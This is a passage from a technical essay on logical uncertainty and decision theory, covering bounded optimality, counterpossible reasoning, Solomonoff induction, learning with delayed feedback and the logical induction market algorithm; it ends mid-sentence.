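An advocate of expected utility can reply that the agent gets its probabilities from past experience of similar cases. The agent may have seen millions of digits of pi, about half of them even. It may also have run its program on earlier digits and recorded what the program printed, how often the answer proved correct and how long each run took. From these records it can get everything the expected utility formula needs, including a probability for each result, a reason to trust the result and an estimate of how long the program will take. The agent treats the program's output much as it would treat a thermometer reading it has not yet seen. On this view, mathematical uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty and needs no new theory.

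Horvitz and colleagues applied this approach to a medical problem. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she doesn't need it, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors don't treat it immediately, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. Treatment is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

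The program holds its medical knowledge in a network of probabilities, which together with the patient's symptoms determines the probability of respiratory failure. Calculating that probability can take too long, so the program is in the same position as the agent with the program for pi. Horvitz and colleagues use φ for the probability the program would report if it finished, and give the program a probability distribution over φ. If it has to act at once, it uses the average of that distribution. It can also estimate how the distribution is likely to change with more computing, and should stop computing when the value of computation is no longer positive.

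Horvitz and colleagues tested one method on a network of 37 variables describing patients in intensive care. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on a probability and gradually narrows the gap between them. In a typical case on the computer they used, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds the bounds would be about 0.25 apart. If the bounds were then 0.4 and 0.65 and the threshold for treatment were 0.3, the program should recommend the ventilator without waiting for an exact figure, since no figure between the bounds would change the decision. In sample cases, they found that the program could cross the decision threshold well before it finished the calculation.

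The program and its inputs determine how fast the bounds converge, but the researchers estimated the speed from past runs. They also proposed that a system use its idle time to generate plausible cases, solve them and record how its methods performed. This is strong evidence for the practical part of the reply. A system can be uncertain about the result of a calculation and still decide sensibly whether to continue it, without a general account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

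The system couldn't get every number from experience, though. Even if it knew that the answer lay between 0.4 and 0.65, it wouldn't know how likely the answer was to be near either end. Horvitz and colleagues assumed that every value between the bounds was equally likely. They considered this reasonable for an agent that knew only the bounds. The assumption serves the same purpose as the probability of one half in the bet on pi. With more records, the system could use observed frequencies instead, but it would still have to decide which earlier calculations were similar enough to count.

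### Defining the best program

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so an agent could ask how long to spend on the estimate, then how long to spend on that question. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that choosing the best computations for a decision is often harder than making the decision. In chess with a time limit for each move, a player with ideal type II rationality would examine the lines of play that lead to the best move any search could select in that time. Identifying those lines beforehand might take far longer than the limit.

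Russell and Subramanian therefore changed what the designer is supposed to optimise. Designers write the program that produces an agent's acts and thoughts, so the program is what they should optimise. A program has *bounded optimality* if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given class of environments. Horvitz had used the term in 1987 for making the best use of computing resources, and warned that it might not be well defined in every setting, partly because a system that checked whether it was using its time in the best way would use up some of that time. Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the agent to check anything about itself.

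The definition has these ingredients:

- a machine *M*, with the finite set *L* of programs that it can run;
- a class of environments *E*, with a probability *p*(*E*) for each;
- a utility function *U*, which gives a value to the whole history of events in an environment.

When *M* runs a program *l* in an environment *E*, it produces a particular history, *h*(*l*, *M*, *E*). The value of the program is its average utility over the environments,

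*V*(*l*, *M*) = Σ *p*(*E*) · *U*(*h*(*l*, *M*, *E*)),

and a bounded-optimal program is any member of *L* for which this value is highest.

Because the history includes every delay, a program gets no credit for an answer that arrives too late. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with calculative rationality, the ability to eventually return the choice that would have been right at the start. If an offer to bet on the parity of a digit closes in a minute, an agent that takes an hour to find the parity is calculatively rational but misses the bet. A calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move.

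At least one program always meets the standard, because the machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions against a given population of grandmasters. The definition makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is. The program doesn't have to reason logically, calculate expected utilities or contain any credences. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent may not represent it at all.

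The by-product view is clearest in a class of ten billion bets on pi, one for each digit from the ten-billionth onwards. The agent is equally likely to face any of them and has a minute to answer. If it accepts, it wins ten dollars if the digit is even and loses eight if it is odd. If about half of the digits are even, a program that always accepts will earn about one dollar a bet, and a program that always declines will earn nothing. If the stakes vary from bet to bet, a program that accepts whenever the possible win is larger than the possible loss will do better than either. It behaves like an agent with a credence of one half that each digit is even, but it only compares two numbers. The zero-value objection doesn't apply to it, because it has no credences that could be incoherent.

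The best program for this class might also use its eight megabytes to store the parity of at most 67 million digits, less than one per cent of the positions, and never lose on those. On the rest it would have to bet as if the chances were even, unless the digits have a pattern that it could exploit with a minute of computing. If the class contained only one bet, any program that happened to give the right answer would be the best, just as the luckiest agent has the most coherent credences about a single digit. The definition therefore supports a credence of one half only when the class of bets is wide.

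It also requires the designer to assign a probability to each environment and to estimate how the programs being compared would perform. In the bets on pi, the agent no longer needs to know that roughly half of the digits are even, but the designer has to use that fact when choosing the agent's program.

### What Russell and Subramanian prove

Nobody can identify the best program for most machines and environments, so Russell and Subramanian study a simple kind of agent for which they can. The agent faces a series of separate decisions and has a stock of procedures for making them. Each procedure has a running time *t* and a quality *q*, the expected reward from acting on its recommendation at the start of the episode. A program is a sequence of procedures. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the agent follows the recommendation of the completed procedure with the highest *q*.

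If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality *q* among those that finish in time. If each unit of time instead lowers utility by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *t* is its running time.

These results reproduce the solution to the bet on pi. Betting at once has a quality of 1 and takes essentially no time. Running the program before choosing has a quality of 5 and takes an hour. If each hour subtracts 2, running the program has a net value of 3 and is better. If each hour subtracts 5, its net value is 0, so the agent should bet at once. With a one-minute deadline, the agent can only bet at once or decline, and betting is better. The agent can follow the right policy in each case without comparing the options itself, because the designer has already compared them. However,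 the qualities of 1 and 5 still depend on how often the digit is even.

An uncertain deadline makes the problem more interesting, because a sequence can then do better than any single procedure. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and that the agent earns nothing if it has no recommendation by then. A quick procedure takes two seconds and has a quality of 0.4, while a slow one takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.7. Used alone, the quick procedure finishes in time with probability 0.8 and is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The slow one finishes half the time and is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the agent runs the quick procedure and then the slow one, it has only the quick answer when the deadline falls between two and seven seconds, and has the better answer after that. The sequence is worth

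0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41.

Russell and Subramanian give methods for constructing the best sequence from any set of procedures. For a general distribution of deadlines, the computation required grows with the procedures' total running time multiplied by the square of their number. For some distributions, including the exponential, it grows only with the square of the number of procedures.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the theory with a simulated mail-sorting machine. A camera photographs the address on each letter, and a neural network tries to read the postal code to choose the letter's bin. The next letter may arrive at any time, and the machine must then act on the best reading it has. If no network has finished, it sends the letter to a reject bin. An existing system used a single network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian compared the best single network with the best sequence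 chosen from forty networks of different speeds. They assumed that slower networks were more accurate, according to a simple formula.

Both arrangements did best when letters arrived about every ten seconds on average. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second than the best single network, with the same computing power. Its advantage grew when arrival times became more variable, because it could produce a rough reading quickly and improve it if time allowed, while a single network produced nothing unless it finished. The 7 per cent figure depends on the assumed relation between speed and accuracy, but the simulation shows that a designer can gain by optimising the whole program instead of choosing the best single procedure.

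Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve in a larger space of programs, so they also define a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if speeding up the machine by some fixed factor would make the program's worst result, in all sufficiently complex environments, at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine. A program can therefore meet the standard even if it is slower than the best one by a constant factor, a difference computer scientists usually ignore when they compare algorithms.

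Under this standard, a single program can handle many kinds of time pressure. In the simplest case, it runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two units, then for four, and continues doubling. If the real deadline comes at time *T*, the first deadline on the list at or after *T* is less than 2*T*, and running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4*T*. A machine four times as fast will therefore have finished them all by *T*, with an answer at least as good as the original machine could have produced. The designer doesn't need to know the deadline in advance, provided the agent gets a signal when the deadline arrives.

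The other results take the procedures' qualities as given, but a further theorem lets a learning procedure outside the agent estimate them from practice episodes while it searches for better procedures. If the procedures it finds are within ε of the best for their running times, and its quality estimates are within *d* of the truth, the program built from them falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2*d*. With enough episodes, the learner can make both errors small with high probability, at least for the kinds of procedure that the theorem covers. A designer could therefore use practice bets to learn how much accepting at once is worth on average, without a theory of credences in mathematical statements. But the learner needs the payoff of each practice episode, so for bets on pi somebody must already have computed the digits used for practice.

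## The case that maximising utility is itself a problem of logical uncertainty

The 2011 commenter thought that whoever solves the problem of maximising utility will have dealt with logical uncertainty along the way. Soares reversed this in his 2016 comments on the anonymous reviews, writing that one can think of the whole AI problem as a particular logical uncertainty problem, that of finding an input that makes the output of a certain function large. This *reduces* maximisation to logical uncertainty, meaning that a solution to logical uncertainty would yield a solution to maximisation.

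### Choosing as estimating a function

The function, *f*, takes the agent's next action, encoded as a number, and returns another number for how good the universe is if the agent takes that action. In the original bet on pi, *f*(decline) is 0, and *f*(buy) is 6 if the ten-billionth digit is odd and −4 if it is even. So *f*(buy) is a definite number, but because the agent has only a minute, it is logically uncertain which. The expected utility of buying, which is 1, is the agent's estimate of *f*(buy), and the agent buys because 1 is more than 0.

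According to Soares, the agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty to optimise *f*, while its designers need decision theory to pick the right *f*, because "if the agent takes that action" can be understood in more than one way. He found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle.

### Uncertainty about the physical world

The bet on pi is an unusually favourable example for this argument because the agent is uncertain only about mathematics. Most decisions also depend on physical facts such as the weather. Soares answered that physical uncertainty is logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail, plus uncertainty about where we are in the universe. He therefore expected that good tools for logical uncertainty would probably cover empirical uncertainty too.

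Suppose an agent knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its initial state. Tomorrow's weather follows from these, but the agent may be unable to forecast rain simply because it hasn't done the calculation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent like this, which is certain of the one mathematical description that fits its universe but uncertain about most of the consequences. The universe may also contain many places that look the same to the agent, and rain may be coming in only some of them. In that case, even the full calculation wouldn't tell the agent whether it will rain where it is.

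This account assumes that the agent already knows the laws and the initial state. A physicist who doubts whether a proposed law is true has a further uncertainty, beyond what the law entails and where she is. The account also assumes that the laws are deterministic, or that everything they allow happens somewhere. The laws might allow an atom either to decay in the next minute or not. If only one of these happens, an agent could know the laws and its own location perfectly and still not know which. If both happen, in different branches of the universe, the agent is uncertain only about which branch it is in.

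One could treat doubt about the laws in the same way by supposing that every mathematically possible universe exists. An agent unsure of the laws would then be unsure which universe it was in. Dai (2009) proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as the default setting for a general decision theory, on the grounds that we can't rule it out. But the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each universe, and it is hard to see how mathematics alone could settle that.

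A more modest version of the reduction puts the agent's ordinary credences into the definition of *f*. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the bookmaker will pay up. If the digit is odd, *f*(buy) is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5. If it is even, *f*(buy) is still −4. The agent's estimate is ½ × 5 − ½ × 4 = 0.5, so it buys. Its remaining uncertainty about *f* is mathematical, but the 90 per cent came from experience of bookmakers. In this form, choosing well reduces to logical uncertainty only for an agent that already has its ordinary credences.

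### Supposing what one will not do

Picking the right *f* is also harder than the notation makes it look. Demski and Garrabrant compare someone playing a video game with a robot acting in the world. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. The robot is part of its environment, and its choice is one more fact about that environment. Somebody must separate the robot from everything else before describing its situation as a function of its action, and Demski and Garrabrant think this separation is most of the work.

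If the agent is a deterministic program, it can produce only one output in a given situation. "This program outputs 'buy'" is then a mathematical statement, like "the digit is odd". To compare buying with declining, the agent has to consider what would happen if it took each action, and one of these suppositions is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*.

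*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, considers only what an action causes, so it holds the other copy's action fixed. If the other copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is always better by 1, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein would instead have the agent suppose that its program outputs "cooperate" wherever it runs. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both copies cooperate. Many decision theorists defend defecting even against a perfect copy. They can do all the arithmetic,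 so they disagree with Soares and Fallenstein about which function to maximise.

An anonymous reviewer had written that a theory of such suppositions would help with logical uncertainty, but not the other way round. Soares used the two copies to argue that logical uncertainty comes first, because a general method for this kind of reasoning has to give probabilities both to "the function I'm computing outputs 'cooperate'" and to its negation, though one of them is impossible.

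The usual tools fail here. The probability of B given A is Pr(A and B) ÷ Pr(A), which is 0 ÷ 0 if the agent is certain that it won't do A. Logical implication can be worse, because a false statement implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either five dollars or ten. It searches for a proof that taking the five would pay more, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

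1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The program does get 5, and the part about the ten holds trivially because the program doesn't take the ten.
3. The program can work through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. So P is provable, and the program takes the five.

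An agent that is unsure what it will do avoids the division by zero, but its estimates can still be absurd. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered the same choice for an agent whose credences come from a logical inductor, which sets them through a simulated betting market. A betting strategy that starts with most of the money can bet that the ten will turn out badly if the agent takes it, with the bet void otherwise. The agent then takes the five, so the strategy loses nothing and can do the same next time. One participant in the post's discussion noted that inductors with some extra logical constraints handle this example correctly, but Garrabrant meant the example to illustrate a problem that also arises when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to. A good theory of logical uncertainty therefore doesn't guarantee a good *f*, which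 is why Soares needed decision theory as well.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions whether the agent has to suppose anything impossible. It could suppose "I am the kind of agent who buys", which is possible because such agents could exist. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, similarly argues that the problem arises only for an agent that is certain which function it computes. Few people are, but he grants that an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be. This is a good reply for the agent's own action, but the bounded agent in the bet also has to suppose that the digit is odd, and that may be impossible whatever kind of agent it is.

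Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, concede that they have no satisfying account of counterpossibles but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz replies that mathematicians who suppose something false accept whatever they can derive from it, including a contradiction, and an agent that reasoned this way about its own actions could conclude anything. Standard theories of "if … would" statements don't help, because they make every counterpossible vacuously true, as Kocurek notes in the survey *Counterpossibles*. I think the comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that has not yet found a contradiction, such as one with a minute to consider a distant digit of pi, rather than one that has already proved what it will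 do.

### Dai's "mathematical intuition"

Dai's 2009 post was the first sketch of what became updateless decision theory, and it shows exactly where a theory of choice needs a theory of logical uncertainty. Let *S* be the agent's program, *X* its memories and observations, and *Y* an output it might give. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that runs *S* as one of its parts. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so it considers a whole list of them. For each *Y*, it asks how the programs on the list would run if *S* returned *Y*, and then picks the *Y* with the highest value of

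Σ P*ʏ*(*E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* is one way for all the programs on the list to run, U(*E*) is its value to the agent, and P*ʏ*(*E*) is its probability if *S* returns *Y*. An *updateless agent* of this kind follows the policy its initial beliefs rate best, without revising those beliefs before choosing, which causes trouble when a digit of pi takes the place of a coin toss.

The probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". It has to work out, for instance, that a copy of *S* elsewhere will also return *Y*. Dai assumed that the agent had this subroutine but left it undefined because he regarded mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. In the bet on pi, the relevant program computes the digit, runs *S* on the bookmaker's offer and works out the winnings. The formula gives buying a value of 1 only if the subroutine supplies a probability of one half that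 the digit is odd. Ten years earlier, Dai had asked where the one tenth in his puzzle about pi came from. In his theory of choice, such probabilities come from the subroutine, but he still had no answer to how it should arrive at them.

Dai was also unsure about the rest of the formula, and called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved that problem. He allowed that a theory of logical uncertainty might change the rule for choosing as well as supply its probabilities, whereas the 2011 commenter took maximising utility as given and derived everything else from it.

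### Whether the two reductions match

If each problem reduces to the other, neither reduction shows that we can do without a theory of either. Computer scientists often prove that two problems reduce to each other. They conclude that a fast method for one would give a fast method for the other, but they still treat both as problems to be solved. If logical uncertainty were not worth studying because it is a subproblem of maximising expected utility, then by Soares's argument maximisation would not be worth studying either, because it is a subproblem of logical uncertainty.

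The two reductions also have different starting points. One starts with a finished agent that maximises utility well within its limits, and infers the agent's credences from what it will pay for tickets. If it will pay up to five dollars for a ticket that pays ten dollars if the digit is odd, it is acting on a credence of one half. This reveals the agent's credence but doesn't explain why that credence is reasonable. Soares's reduction starts with a theory of good credences and uses it to build the agent, which estimates *f* for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

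That works for two actions, but not for a very large number. If the action is to send a message of 100 binary digits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ options. An agent that evaluated a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. It has to decide which messages to consider, and a good credence about each one doesn't settle that. This is the problem of metareasoning, which Horvitz, Russell and Wefald had worked on. Soares's reduction therefore needs a way of allocating time as well as the right *f*.

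Optimising a function doesn't always require credences either. In one of Dai's examples, a program must predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white. It could generate prediction rules at random, compute each rule's average score, and keep the best. After enough attempts it would probably have a rule close to the ideal one, without ever assigning a probability to a rule being good. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a case from 2002 in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a form of search modelled on natural selection, to look for an oscillating circuit. The search produced a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a warning about relying on tests, but the search also found a solution that nobody had foreseen, without using credences.

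Both searches could measure how well a candidate performed. But in the bet on pi, finding the value of *f*(buy) takes an hour, so an agent with a minute has nothing to compare. Soares and Fallenstein's paper on counterpossibles describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each. Against its copy, it finds no proof that it can get 3, then proves that cooperating gets 2, and cooperates. If it had only a minute for the bet on pi, it would find no proof that buying wins, prove that declining gets 0, and decline, even if the ticket cost one cent.

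To do better, the agent needs some estimate of *f*(buy). A rough score that isn't a probability will do if it puts the actions in the right order. But an agent that chooses the highest rough score tends to choose an overestimate, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss as the "optimiser's curse". Suppose there are a hundred tickets, all worth nothing, and a quick calculation values each at one dollar too much or one dollar too little, at random. Some ticket will almost certainly score a dollar, and an agent that trusts the scores will turn down a sure fifty cents to get it. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by allowing for how unreliable the scores are, but to make it the agent needs credences about how far its quick calculations are likely to be from the true values of *f*.

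## Whether ordinary learning from experience covers mathematical facts

In the 2011 forum thread that produced the three-way dilemma, one participant denied that mathematics poses a special problem. "There's really only uncertainty," the participant wrote, arguing that uncertainty about mathematics is much the same as any other kind. Solomonoff induction is an ideal way of learning from experience that no computer can carry out, but the participant thought a computable approximation should be enough. To cover mathematics, a programmer would run many computations and feed the results to the learner as one more stream of data.

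Horvitz and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they used records of past runs to predict how long a medical calculation would take. But they had to choose which past cases were similar enough to use. The forum proposal requires a single learner that can make this choice itself for any mathematical statement.

### What the approximation is supposed to approximate

Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit of a binary string. Imagine writing a computer program by tossing a coin for each of its binary digits. The chance of producing a particular program of ten digits is about one in a thousand, and for twenty digits it is about one in a million. The method takes the probability of a string *x* to be the chance that a program written in this way prints *x* at the start of its output:

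M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that do so, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in binary digits. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is M(*x*1) ÷ M(*x*). Programs that disagree with the data drop out of the sum, and the shortest survivors carry most of the weight. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, list what makes this attractive: every computable sequence gets some probability, simpler hypotheses get more, and the method predicts at least as well as any computable rival, apart from a constant amount of error.

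Nobody can compute M, because some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general test can identify them. Another participant in the thread asked what would count as a good approximation. They compared M with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting. That function grows faster than any computable function, so every computable substitute eventually falls far short of it. The defender replied that the length of the shortest program that prints a given file is also uncomputable, yet compression software such as PKZIP gives useful estimates of it.

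The comparison with the busy beaver is partly right. Running every program for longer and longer gives estimates of M(*x*) that rise towards the true value, but no one can tell at any stage how far below it they still are. The error can't exceed 1, because M(*x*) is a probability. But a prediction is the ratio of two values of M, which are both tiny for long strings, so a small error in either can make the prediction badly wrong.

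For the digits of pi, a closer approximation to Solomonoff induction would give a time-limited agent worse credences. A short program prints the digits, so after a few thousand of them Solomonoff induction would give nearly all its weight to programs that print pi, and it would be almost certain of the ten-billionth digit. Compression software finds no pattern in the digits and would in effect treat all ten values as equally likely. That is the sensible answer for an agent with a minute to spare, but the software gives it only because it approximates Solomonoff induction poorly. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited time to run its hypotheses, so we can't use it to judge which credences are good when time is short.

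### Axioms with a joint probability of zero

The defender also argued that a predictor of symbols doesn't need credences in statements such as "X and Y", since it only has to predict what comes next. The other participant replied that such a predictor would have no credences about tomorrow's weather either, and that anyone who can encode the weather in a string of symbols can encode "X and Y" too.

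One way to encode mathematics is to number all the statements of arithmetic and let each binary digit of the data give the truth value of one of them. The learner then needs to take the axioms as given. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has infinitely many, because mathematical induction requires a separate axiom for each definable property. Soares reports that Solomonoff induction gives probability zero to all of them being true, so the credence in any statement given the axioms is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. He says this happens because the method treats the induction axioms as independent. If each had an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that the first thousand were all true would be about 0.00004, and the probability that all of them were true would be zero.

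Adding one axiom a day doesn't solve the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the joint probability of the axioms so far has to shrink towards zero. A string that agreed with all of them would be a complete and consistent list marking every statement of arithmetic true or false, including those that the axioms leave open. No program can print such a list, and a program that makes random choices has zero probability of doing so. Solomonoff's hypotheses are all programs, so they all eventually fail. The learner's credences given the first *n* axioms are defined for each *n*, but they come from hypotheses that will fail later, and they may become unreliable as *n* grows.

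This rules out one encoding, but Soares notes many other ways to try to get credences in statements from Solomonoff induction. In the original suggestion, the learner receives a stream of results from computations and doesn't need to condition on any axioms.

### Answers that arrive late

MIRI's researchers tried a version of that suggestion. In the setup Soares describes, a computer runs all programs in parallel and reports each result as it arrives, for instance that program 37 halted at step 10¹⁹ with output 1. The learner must learn to predict what the programs still running will do.

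Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, give the example of a sequence whose *n*th entry is 1 if the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7, and 0 otherwise. The tenth entry, for instance, depends on the ten-billionth digit. A good learner should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each entry being 1 until it can compute the digit. But the digits soon take so long to compute that the learner must make many more predictions before it finds out whether an earlier one was right, and this delay grows without limit.

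It was also unclear what would make 10 per cent the correct probability for a digit that is already fixed. The three researchers set that question aside by replacing the computations with fair coins, for which the correct probability is one half. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. It makes all its predictions about a coin before it learns how that coin landed. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error, so a prediction of one half always receives a penalty of ¼, while a certain prediction receives 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

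Suppose the learner can consult three experts. One always gives heads a probability of one half. The other two are gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails. If the first three coins land tails, the fourth heads and the fifth tails, their total penalties are:

| Coins so far | Predictions | Always one half | Certain of heads | Certain of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
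| Three | 111 | 27.75 | 111 | 0 |
| Four | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 | 1,000 |
| Five | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 | 1,000 |

The expert that always predicts one half is making the best possible predictions, yet after every coin one of the gamblers is ahead of it. Each new coin counts for more than all the earlier ones combined, so a single lucky guess outweighs any number of past mistakes.

A reviewer asked why the paper did not use the standard method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster, which averages the experts' predictions using weights that fall exponentially with each expert's total penalty. Soares replied that this method fails on the coin example. After the fourth coin, the total penalty of the gambler on heads is 166.75 lower than the steady expert's. If the weights are e^(−penalty), the gambler has about 10⁷² times as much weight. The forecaster therefore predicts heads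 with near certainty in all ten thousand predictions about the fifth coin. When the coin lands tails, the forecaster receives a penalty of nearly 10,000, compared with 2,500 for the steady expert.

No forecaster can do well here by the usual measure, *regret*, which is a forecaster's total penalty minus that of the best expert in hindsight. A good method normally brings the average regret per prediction down to zero. But to keep up with both gamblers, a forecaster would have to favour the correct side of every coin, which nobody can do when the coins are fair. Giving later predictions less weight, so that every coin has about the same influence, solves this particular case. However, the problem returns if the *k*th coin comes up for prediction 10^(10^*k*) times, and adjusting the weights to each environment would amount to giving the forecaster the answer in advance.

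The algorithm EvOp compares two experts only on predictions that they made after learning the outcome of the previous prediction in the comparison, so each coin counts once. A gambler's average loss is ½ per coin and the steady expert's is ¼, so the gambler falls further behind over time. EvOp follows the expert with the best worst-case score against any rival, after a penalty for experts further down its list. If one of the experts makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to that expert's.

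Learning from experience can take an extremely long time. Twenty comparisons between the gambler and the steady expert require about 10¹⁹ predictions. For a learner that watches all programs, the proven bound on the waiting time is infinite, because some programs never halt. The results also give no guarantee when the best available expert is merely good.

Standard learning methods usually rely on prompt answers, so the coin example shows that a learner can't just apply one to the results of computations as it would to any other data. But long delays also occur outside mathematics. Someone who forecasts the climate a century ahead has the same trouble, and might also rely on many predictions that will all be right or all be wrong together. The example therefore doesn't show that mathematical uncertainty is of a different kind.

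### Matching frequencies and respecting logic

EvOp also ignores logical relations between statements, so its credences that a program will and won't output 1 need not add up to 1. Another MIRI method from the same period had the opposite fault. It met a standard called inductive coherence, which requires, among other things, that credences in three statements come to add up to 1 if exactly one of the three is provably true. An agent's credences can meet this requirement without matching any observed frequency, as with the credences of 0.99 and 0.01 for the parity of a far digit.

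An agent has to learn about frequencies and logical relations together, rather than learn the frequencies first and then adjust its credences to fit the logic. Suppose A is the statement that a certain far digit of pi is a 7, and B is the statement that a certain slow program will print 1. In the agent's experience, 10 per cent of statements like A have been true and 30 per cent of statements like B. Then the agent finds a short proof that A and B are equivalent. It must now give them the same credence, but the past frequencies are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. The average, 0.2, matches neither, and changing the credence in A also affects the credences in the nine statements that give the digit another value. To choose well, the agent has to learn which frequency is the better guide when a statement belongs to both classes.

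### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction* solves this with a simulated market. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a credence as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If shares in "the ten-billionth digit is odd" cost 50 cents, the bookmaker's ten-dollar ticket is worth five dollars. The market sets new prices every day while a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, the process might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

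The traders are computer programs that decide each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. A trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the usual definition of an efficient program. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. One simple trader compares the prices of a statement and its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other, trading more shares when the gap is wider.

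To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far allow. Let *W* be such an assignment on day *n*, and let *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ be the trades up to that day, including the cash paid and received. The trader *exploits* the market if the values

*W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ),

taken over all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose that shares in 1 + 1 = 2 always cost 50 cents, and that a trader buys one every day. If the proof comes out on day 100, the trader has never risked more than 50 dollars, and from then on its guaranteed profit grows by 50 cents a day.

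A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose each share pays one dollar if its statement is true, and the trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once someone proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares together are worth at least ten dollars.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This is weaker than the traditional demand that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against the agent, because it considers only bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

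### How the algorithm sets the prices

Setting prices requires anticipating the traders' orders, but those orders depend on the prices. For example, the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would do one or the other at every price. Because their orders have to vary continuously with the price, there is always a price in between at which a given trader does neither.

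The algorithm first deals with a single trader. If the trader orders 0.6 − *p* shares at price *p*, with a negative number meaning a sale, the right price is 60 cents, where it doesn't trade. If it buys one share whatever the price, the right price is a dollar, because nobody can gain by buying at that price. For the general case, consider the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, *p* + *T*(*p*))),

where *T*(*p*) is the trader's order. The rule raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the limits of 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at nothing, so it can't make a profit however the truth values turn out. The algorithm searches through possible prices until it finds a set close enough to limit the trader's gain on day *n*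 to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The trader's total gain then never exceeds one dollar.

To guard against every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a single trading firm. It lists all programs with all possible time limits of the permitted kind, so that every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and on day *n* it includes the first *n*. Some traders might lose money without limit and so hide the gains of others. The algorithm therefore gives each one a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has. The *k*th trader on the list takes part with every budget of *b* = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, each time with a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The firm's combined losses can't exceed

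Σ *b* · 2^(−*k*−*b*) = 2 dollars,

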